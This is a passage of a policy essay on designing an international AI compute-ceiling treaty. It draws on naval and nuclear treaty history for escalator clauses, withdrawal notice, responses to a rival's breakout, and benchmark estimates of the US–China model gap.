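The treaty also had a narrower escalator clause for smaller ships. It banned new cruisers above 8,000 tons until 1943, but a party could build up to 10,000 tons if another country's construction materially affected its security. That party had to notify the others and give its reasons, and they then gained the same right. Article 24 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* allowed a party at war to suspend any of its obligations, as long as it specified which. The others would then consult about what they might suspend in turn, and if they failed to agree, each could decide for itself.

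Another article covered advances that, like DeepSeek's, broke no rule. A party could depart from its announced building programme if circumstances changed, but construction by another party within the limits did not count as a change. This provision works if the limits cover what the parties fear. Under a compute ceiling, it would leave a government with no remedy when its rival found a much better algorithm.

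These clauses kept the treaty in force for three years, until the war. This offers only modest support for escalators, because the members were friendly and the countries they feared had stayed outside the treaty. The limits also moved only upwards. That did little harm to a treaty meant to save money and avoid surprises, but an AI ceiling is meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous system. If the parties raise it whenever somebody gets ahead, they will stay in the agreement but may all end up with the dangerous system it was meant to prevent.

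### Readiness under the 1963 test ban

A state can also prepare to respond without changing any limit. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 on condition that the government adopt four safeguards. The government would continue extensive underground testing, maintain its weapons laboratories and keep their scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. President Kennedy gave the Senate written assurances on these points, and it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

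The demand for readiness arose because the collapse of the earlier moratorium had caught the United States unprepared to test in the atmosphere. For years after 1963, the United States maintained facilities on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific in case it had to resume those tests, but it never did.

The safeguards did not require Soviet consent because they broke no rule. They also gave generals and senators who doubted the treaty a reason to support it. But they committed the United States to an underground testing programme that made a complete ban harder to reach, and it carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

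A government in an AI agreement could similarly keep a research team together, have legal authority ready and decide in advance which data centres it would use. In Gan's baseline, a leader that can restart immediately can rely on the agreement for eight months longer than one that needs two months to restart. But a team that is ready to respond to a breakout is also ready to attempt one, so each side would need to declare its standby arrangements and let the other inspect them.

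### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

The 1963 treaty also introduced the withdrawal clause that most later arms agreements copied. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. American negotiators wanted the clause largely because China might soon test a bomb. They first proposed mentioning nuclear explosions by countries outside the treaty, but Moscow disliked such an obvious reference to China, and the two sides settled on vaguer wording. No party used the clause when China later tested a bomb.

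| Agreement | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, no reason needed | Japan, 1934 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three months | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States, 2001 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Six months | United States, 2019 |

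(Finke's survey gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspicious sites. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the notice in return for talks with the United States. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said it needed to wait only one more day. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' agency. Many governments, including the American one, still do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

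The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". The extraordinary events he cited therefore concerned threats from outside the agreement, and he did not accuse Russia of cheating. Russia called the decision a mistake but waited out the six-month notice period, then left another arms treaty the day after the withdrawal took effect.

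In both cases the departing government decided for itself whether the events were extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. The clause could not stop a government that was determined to leave, but it did require the government to give a reason and wait. That gave others time to bargain, and in 1993 this delayed withdrawal by almost ten years.

Some drafters have tried to stop states from leaving when they are most tempted to. Finke cites the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. If the departing state is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. The 1936 naval treaty, by contrast, let states suspend their obligations in wartime. No nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty, so nobody knows whether its rule would hold under pressure.

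### How much notice an AI agreement should require

Finke has proposed terms for ending an AI agreement that caps training compute. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out what conditions must be met before the parties can safely raise the cap. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

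The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, an outsider that has just bought enough chips still has to build a data centre to house them, and the parties should be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest schedule Finke found for a gigawatt-scale data centre was twelve months, but one developer had completed a frontier facility in about four. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so a shorter notice period would be unusual.

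Finke explicitly assumes that the parties cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases and that construction does not get faster. Good chip tracking would give the parties earlier warning, so they could safely accept a longer notice period.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over later withdrawals. The naval treaty is an awkward example, because any party could end it on two years' notice after a minimum term, and Japan did. Leaving out the clause might also backfire. Finke assumes elsewhere that mainly reputation holds the great powers to the agreement, and accepts that a state with no lawful exit is more likely to cheat. A legislature may also refuse to ratify a treaty that doesn't allow withdrawal.

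Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse at the end of the fixed term will prepare for that date. A surprise advance in the fifth year could also end the agreement without anyone withdrawing, because it would lapse if the parties failed to agree on renewal.

The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. It has no expiry date, and a state that wanted to withdraw would have to cite extraordinary events and give a year's notice. During that year it would have to help inspectors ensure it could not build dangerous AI afterwards, by handing over its large chip clusters or making them unusable. After leaving, it would be treated like any other outsider, for which Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of its AI development. In effect, a state that left would still be unable to do what the agreement forbids. A coalition might impose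 this on a small country, but it is hard to picture the United States or China giving up its chips in order to leave.

### When notice delays the answer to a breakout

A notice period protects a state whose rival leaves lawfully. If the rival cheats instead, the notice period holds back the victim. In Gan's baseline, the follower's catch-up time has to be at least 6.89 months plus any delay before the leader restarts. If the leader has to give four months' notice first, the requirement is

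4 + 6.89 = 10.89 months

Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 10.25 at month 6, so the agreement meets the requirement at the start but has failed by month 6. Interpolating between the two figures puts the failure in about the fourth month. If the leader needs one more month to get its researchers and chips back to work, the requirement rises to 11.89 months and the agreement lasts less than two weeks. With four months' notice, halving the cost of monitoring would lower the requirement to 7.45 months and let the agreement last until month 16 or 17.

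Finke's four months suit the danger from an outsider that has chips but no data centre, because it cannot train anything for several months. But a party that cheats already has data centres, and a better algorithm requires no construction. A state with proof of a breach should therefore be able to suspend its own obligations much sooner than a state that merely wants to leave.

In 2019 the United States announced that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, because Russia had built a forbidden missile. It gave the required six months' notice and suspended its own obligations the next day. Washington had first publicly accused Russia in 2014, and the delay was due to politics rather than the treaty's legal requirements. The parties to an AI agreement would need to settle in advance what counts as proof, or they could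 spend longer arguing than the response window allows.

The standard of proof has to be fairly high, because a false accusation would also free the accuser from the agreement's limits. In the earlier example, a surprise followed by one adverse inspection report left a 75 percent chance that the rival had cheated. A second adverse report, independent and equally reliable, would raise this to about 98 percent. But if both inspection teams had relied on the same faulty chip register, the second report would raise the probability much less.

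Inspectors will not always produce two reports, especially if the accused party refuses to let them in. The agreement could treat refusing entry past a deadline as a breach, much as the naval powers acted on Japan's silence in 1938. A government with secrets to protect would then have to either let inspectors see them or release its rival from the ceiling.

### Competitor clauses in company policies

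AI companies already have rules for responding to a competitor that takes fewer precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to certain safeguards once a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

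This clause looks a lot like Rosendorff and Milner's costly exception. The announcement would embarrass the company, and its safeguards could not fall below the competitor's, though those might be weak. A rival's commercial success is not enough to trigger the clause. OpenAI had rated o1 only a medium risk under the previous version of the framework, so R1, which was about as capable, probably would not have qualified, even though it alarmed investors.

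Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The company had also promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it replaced the policy. The new policy's rationale is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

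Anthropic's experience counts somewhat against the theory. It had an escape clause that seems to have been moderately burdensome to use, and it gave up the promise anyway. This may be because escape clauses suit temporary shocks, such as a bad year for steelmakers, and competition between AI developers was not going to end. A rival's better algorithm would also last. A temporary exception may preserve an agreement for a few months after a surprise, but the parties would then have to change the limits to fit the new situation.

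The new policy also has the same weakness as Amodei's rule for national slowdowns, because a release like R1 could cut the estimate of Anthropic's lead overnight.

Company policies are weak evidence about treaties, since each company interprets its own escape clause and can rewrite it alone. But they do show that developers who take the risks seriously still want an escape clause in case others race ahead, and governments will presumably want one too.

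### A graded response to a release like DeepSeek's

The invented case from the discussion of inspections shows how the parts might fit together. A Chinese company declared a training run at four fifths of the ceiling, but its open-weight model seems to come from a run at five times the ceiling. The timings below are illustrative.

| Stage | When | What the parties may do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | First three days | Ask for an explanation, which the other side must give |
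| Inquiry | Until day 30 | Inspect the site and records, and put declared restart teams on standby |
| Adjusted limit | Days 31 to 90, if nobody broke a rule | Change the ceiling for six months while they negotiate |
| Matching suspension | From day 31, if inspectors confirm a breach | Train up to the size of the breach, under inspection |
| Exit | At any time, on four months' notice | Leave the agreement |

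Consultation might settle the matter if the Americans had overestimated the model, but in this case the tests confirm that it is as good as it looked. The inquiry then finds that the declaration was true, so the company's methods are about six times as efficient as anyone else's. China has broken no rule, but a Chinese training run at the ceiling now achieves as much as six American ones. The next table shows what each side could achieve with a run at its own ceiling, with the old level set to 1.

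| Response | China | United States | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the ceiling alone | 6 | 1 | The United States stays behind |
| Divide everyone's ceiling by six | 1 | 1/6 | The United States stays just as far behind |
| Multiply only the American ceiling by six | 6 | 6 | Both can build much more dangerous models |
| Divide only the Chinese ceiling by six | 1 | 1 | China pays for an honest discovery |
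| Share the method and divide everyone's ceiling by six | 1 | 1 | China gives up a valuable secret |

Only the last two rows restore equality without adding to the danger. If the ceiling fell only for the country that made the discovery, its companies would learn to keep discoveries secret. Sharing the method seems the better option, though China would want something in return, perhaps a technical secret of similar value or looser American chip controls.

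A company like DeepSeek might make this easier, since it published the methods behind R1 along with the weights. Once American engineers had learned those methods, the parties could lower the ceiling for everybody without leaving the Americans behind. Outsiders would learn the methods too, so the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall along with the ceiling.

If the inquiry instead found an undeclared run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the United States could suspend its ceiling and train one model of that size. Inspectors would stay on the site, and the new model's weights would remain in a monitored building until China had accounted for the illegal run and accepted closer inspection. The purpose would be to show that cheating brings no lasting advantage and to guard against a better model that China had not released. The United States would hardly need the new model to catch up, since it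 could download the Chinese one.

The American response would take about five weeks, counting the month of inquiry and a week to restart. In Gan's baseline, that would let the agreement hold until nearly month 14. Without the option to suspend, the United States would have to give four months' notice after the inquiry, and the agreement would fail almost at once.

If the advance came from a country outside the agreement, neither party would be at fault. They could raise the ceiling together, as the naval powers did in 1938. But it would be safer to first try to cut off the outsider's chip supply or persuade it to join, as long as they would still have time to leave the agreement if that failed.

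A dishonest government could exploit every stage of the procedure. An accused party could drag out the consultation, and if each change needed its consent, it could block the procedure. The naval treaty dealt with this by letting each party act alone if talks failed. But that gave any party that wanted more freedom an incentive to make the talks fail, which is a good reason to keep the permitted response small.

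China or the United States could demand an inquiry after every release by the other to learn how its rival's laboratories work. To discourage this, the agreement could allow each side only a few inquiries a year and require the accuser to open a comparable site of its own. These conditions would impose the kind of moderate burden that Rosendorff and Milner recommend, and a government with a serious suspicion would probably accept them.

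Developers in both countries would like higher ceilings so that they can train larger models. A company could exaggerate a result to frighten the other government into asking for an increase, and the company's own government might gladly agree. To guard against this, the parties could make the ceiling harder to raise than to lower, and set a maximum that no emergency increase may exceed.

A suspension could also serve as cover for a breakout. A government that had prepared for months might use a small violation as an excuse to train every model it had planned. Limiting its response to the size of the proven violation would help, but only while inspectors remained on site. A government might also cheat through a series of violations, each too small to justify a suspension, so inspectors should add them up over time.

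A government might abuse the notice of withdrawal by giving notice after every quarrel, cancelling it in exchange for concessions shortly before it took effect, and reviving it later if it chose, as North Korea did. The drafters could easily prevent such revivals by stating that a cancelled notice has no further effect, so that a state that changes its mind again must wait the full four months.

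## Preparing the public and legislators for rival advances

Inspectors might need a month to investigate a surprise advance, and politicians are unlikely to stay quiet for that long. After DeepSeek released R1, the stock market fell within a week and members of Congress introduced bills within three weeks. A government that wants to wait for the inspectors has to persuade legislators and voters to wait too. That should be easier if they already expect the rival to make progress.

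### From a test score to a political problem

Most people never see a technical report, but they may hear a simple comparison drawn from it. In January 2025 journalists compared DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. Mok thought the comparison unfair, because only the American totals included the cost of chips and of data centres that would also serve customers. He estimated that DeepSeek's 10,000 older Nvidia chips alone would have cost close to $80 million.

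Test scores mislead in a similar way. In October 2026, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 percent behind the best American one, the smallest gap on record, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He was comparing scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the figure four days later. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from another index, on which the leading Chinese model had 47 points and the leading American one 65, a gap of 28 percent.

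Newer American models and a change in the second index explain part of the difference, but the choice of test also matters a great deal. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one set of mathematics problems, the Chinese model scored 96 percent and the American model 99 percent. On a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46 and 79 percent, so a newspaper could truthfully report a gap of either 3 or 33 percentage points.

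Rankings also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September the model had fallen to ninth because other companies had released better ones, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

A market fall makes a rival's advance a bigger news story. Few voters know what a benchmark score means, but they could easily understand Nvidia losing $589 billion in market value in one day. They could also try DeepSeek's app, which became the most popular free app in Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries. In GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*, the technology policy consultant Justin Sherman warned against basing policy on the mood of the stock market, "reductive China panic in Washington" and inflated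 industry claims. Nobody seems to have measured how much the crash added to the pressure on politicians, who reacted less strongly than investors.

Some of the people who explain a rival's advance to the public gain from making it sound dramatic. OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked for freedom to train on copyrighted work. DeepSeek had an interest in appearing to spend as little as possible, and Mok thought it had chosen its cost measure for that reason. Adam Segal, one of the fellows Froman consulted, quoted a boast in China Daily that surpassing ChatGPT was "a historic moment" for a Chinese model. American companies that want government help can quote such boasts as evidence of danger. The companies may be right, so legislators need a way to check the claim besides asking who benefits from it.

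Finally, leaders may act because they fear looking passive, but voters may give them more room than they think. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. On average, respondents mildly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and also that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The survey came long before R1, and a president may worry less about the average voter than about an effective attack from a political opponent.

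### Eisenhower and the missile gap

Eisenhower faced such opponents after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Five days later he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He had some grounds for confidence, because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, but he could not tell the public about the flights.

Events then made him look complacent. In November the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board, and in December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket exploded on the pad. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on the country's missile and space programmes. Someone leaked parts of a secret report, written for the president, that predicted a dangerous Soviet lead in missiles.

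Ordinary Americans were perhaps less alarmed than journalists and politicians had described, as Donald Michael found when he reviewed the polls in *The Beginning of the Space Age and American Public Opinion* (1960). Eisenhower's approval rating did fall by about 20 points during 1957, but a recession and the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock also hurt him.

The controversy continued after the shock had faded. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the United States would have 70. Senator Stuart Symington told Eisenhower that the official estimates of Soviet missiles were too low. One of his main sources was a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

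Meanwhile the U-2 photographs showed few signs of the predicted missiles, though the planes had covered only part of the country. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961, when they showed that the Soviets had four missiles. Eisenhower had been broadly right, but he had asked the public to trust him without showing them why, and his critics could always reply that he had missed something.

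Eisenhower's private briefings for his opponents did not solve the problem. When Kennedy asked Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, about the missile gap in the summer of 1960, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department, so Kennedy had little reason to give up a useful campaign issue.

### Rusk's warning of a Chinese bomb

Four years later the Johnson administration warned the public before a rival's advance. On 29 September 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon explode its first nuclear device. He added that a first explosion would not give China a stockpile of weapons or modern means of delivering them, and that the United States had already taken the possibility into account in its military planning. China tested its bomb 17 days later.

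Rusk was wise to say only that a test might happen soon. In late August, American intelligence analysts had concluded that a test would probably not take place until after the end of the year. If Rusk had published that estimate, the government would have been proved wrong within weeks. His statement would have been correct whether or not a test soon followed, and he had also told people in advance how to judge one.

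On the day of the test, President Johnson could say that it had not surprised his government and that nobody should overestimate its military significance. He was less than three weeks from an election against Barry Goldwater, who had accused him of weakness towards communism, but the Chinese bomb did not become a major political issue as the missile gap had.

It is hard to know how much Rusk's warning helped. Khrushchev fell from power the same week and drew much of the attention, and one Chinese bomb threatened Americans far less than a thousand Soviet missiles would have. No poll seems to separate the effect of the warning from that of these other causes. But the warning took almost no effort, and under an AI agreement, a government notified of a rival's release could issue a similar one.

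### What the public measurements show

Officials cannot warn people sensibly unless they know roughly what to expect. Several organisations now publish estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

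CAISI runs its own tests. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates ability and difficulty together. If model *i* has ability *θ* and task *j* has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI converts the results to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

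In July the agency tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cybersecurity it was closer to the frontier, about level with Opus 4.6, released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow cybersecurity tests. When AISI asked models to carry out a whole simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

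| Source | What it compared | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, narrow cybersecurity tasks | 4.3 months |
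| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, any country | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI and from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They do not measure the gap between countries, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware reported in November that tighter controls on rented chips and on distillation might push the Chinese lag to nine months. Someone could pick four months from this list to argue that China was closing in, or eight or nine to argue the opposite.

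An official estimate should therefore use one definition and appear on fixed dates, perhaps every three months. If it appeared only after a surprise, people would suspect the government of choosing whichever figure suited it.

The definition would also have to change once a pause began. If both countries stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month as the leader's models aged. A seven-month lag would become 19 months after a year of perfect compliance, although neither side's models had changed. Americans would think they were getting safer, but in Gan's model, growing compute would be shortening the time a country that cheated would need to catch up. During a pause, it would be better to publish the difference in test scores along with an estimate of catch-up time.

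### A worked example of an expected range

Suppose a government publishes a forecast, based on Epoch's record, that the next leading Chinese model will probably be about seven months behind and that any gap from four to 14 months would be normal.

It then has to allow for errors of measurement. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model of November 2025, Epoch gives a score of 145.1 and a margin of about two points either way. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points correspond to about 1.7 months. A release that seemed to be three months behind might really be nearly five months behind. The government might therefore set its bands as follows:

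- Four to 14 months is normal, and officials publish the routine tests.
- Two to four months calls for a second look, with more tests on unpublished tasks.
- Less than two months, or a Chinese lead, justifies concern and a formal request for an explanation.

A lag of more than 14 months would also deserve attention, because the rival might be keeping its best models to itself.

A new record for the smallest lag is weaker evidence than it sounds that China's position has changed. Suppose the range came from ten past releases and China's position has stayed the same. The next release then has a 1 in 11 chance of showing the smallest lag yet, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that at least one of the next five sets a record is 5 in 15, or one in three. A government that treated every record as an emergency would therefore raise many false alarms.

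The table applies the bands to releases that have already happened.

| Release | Estimated lag | Band |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 1 to 4 months | Anywhere from concern to barely normal |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 7 to 11 months | Normal |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, by DeepSeek's own figures | About 2 months | Second look |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, by CAISI's tests | About 8 months | Normal |
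| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | Normal |

R1's place in the range depends on whether the lag is counted from o1's preview or its full release. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and released the full version in December. Epoch's minimum lag is four months, so it probably counts from the preview. The same choice affects Kimi K2 Thinking, because OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The government would have to choose between announcement and release dates before it published the range, or critics could accuse it of changing the start date afterward.

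R1 may also have set the four-month minimum. If so, a range published just before R1 would not have included a gap that short, though it might have made R1 less shocking, since Americans would at least have expected Chinese models to be months behind instead of years. The forecast would have been more useful for V4 Pro, whose makers claimed near parity.

### Tests, briefings and a first statement

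Tests of a rival's model are most useful if they appear before people form firm opinions about it. CAISI published its first evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 came out and long after investors and politicians had made up their minds about it. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

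Testers have become much faster. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint cybersecurity results for Kimi K3 seven days after its release. The crash came seven days after R1's release. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). On that schedule, an assessment of R1 would have come out four days before the crash.

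Fast tests are narrower. The overall cybersecurity estimate for K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. But in one attempt out of ten, K3 completed the whole attack. A government would need to report both the average and the successful attempt to avoid hiding a real danger or starting a scare.

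Legislators and opposition leaders should hear the expected range before a release. A useful briefing would cover which models might appear in the next few months, what the tests can and cannot detect, and how the agreement allows each side to respond to a surprise. It should also give legislators figures they can quote in public. Eisenhower could not offer such figures because his evidence came from secret flights, but anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests.

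The briefing would also be a good time to ask legislators how big a lead would be enough, which the people Qian met in Washington could not say. Some legislators would refuse to answer, but a senator who said in March that a four-month lag was acceptable would find it awkward to call the same lag a catastrophe in June.

The two governments could also agree in advance on what they would say in the first hours. A joint statement might read: "The company gave notice of this model on 3 May. American and Chinese testers have begun to examine it and will publish their first results on Friday. Inspectors are comparing the model with the company's declared training run." The governments should not claim that nobody has cheated, because they would not know yet. If the company had failed to give notice, they should admit it.

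No governments seem to have tried a joint statement of this kind for AI. Washington and Beijing used different words to describe even their September 2026 agreement on a dialogue, so they would have to settle the text long before they needed it. American critics might also take a joint statement as a sign that their government was covering for China. The two governments could avoid some of these problems by publishing their test results separately.

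### Objections to preparing opinion

Reassuring test results can be wrong, because testers may underestimate a model if they do not know how to get the best out of it. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and without the prompt the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it was running the models properly. These precautions make underestimation less likely, but it can still happen, especially with a new kind of model.

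Developers can mislead in the other direction. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models only two months old, while CAISI's tests, which included unpublished tasks, found a lag of eight months. Companies may choose tests on which they do well, and published test questions may have been in a model's training data. CAISI chose all its tests before it saw the results, which guards against picking favourable tests afterwards, but the set could still happen to favour American models.

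A government might also reassure people because it wants the credit. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called it dangerous to rely on foreign AI. His department both promotes American technology and employs the testers. Not all of their later findings have suited him. In 2025 they reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 they found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. AISI's match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also supports CAISI's cybersecurity estimate. But Britain is an American ally, and Chinese officials would have more reason to trust results that their own scientists helped produce.

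The hardest objection to answer is that released models may understate private ones. If American companies keep their models private for *x* months on average and Chinese companies for *y* months, then

private lag = public lag + *x* − *y*

Suppose the public lag is seven months. If American companies waited four months to release a model and Chinese companies waited one, the private lag would be ten months. If the waiting times were reversed, the private lag would be four months. Both sides have held models back, as OpenAI did with o3 and DeepSeek did with the early R1 model that it used to improve V3. A public estimate cannot rule out a hidden model, and officials should say so whenever they publish an estimate. Only inspections of the laboratories could narrow this uncertainty.

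A missed forecast could make people trust the government less than if it had made no forecast. The closest evidence comes from outside politics. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) asked people to decide whether to salt roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and errors damaged their trust less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly. These results favour publishing a range over a single figure, but the weather experiment did not test what happens to trust when a rival party accuses the forecaster of lying.

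Better numbers might not calm Washington. People there credit China with hidden advantages, including talent, data and electricity, and Qian answers some of these claims with figures. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for computing.

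A government could publish a few such figures alongside the lag. Chips would be the obvious choice, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But a legislator who wanted to stay worried could find something the government had not measured, as Symington did when he doubted the official missile estimates.
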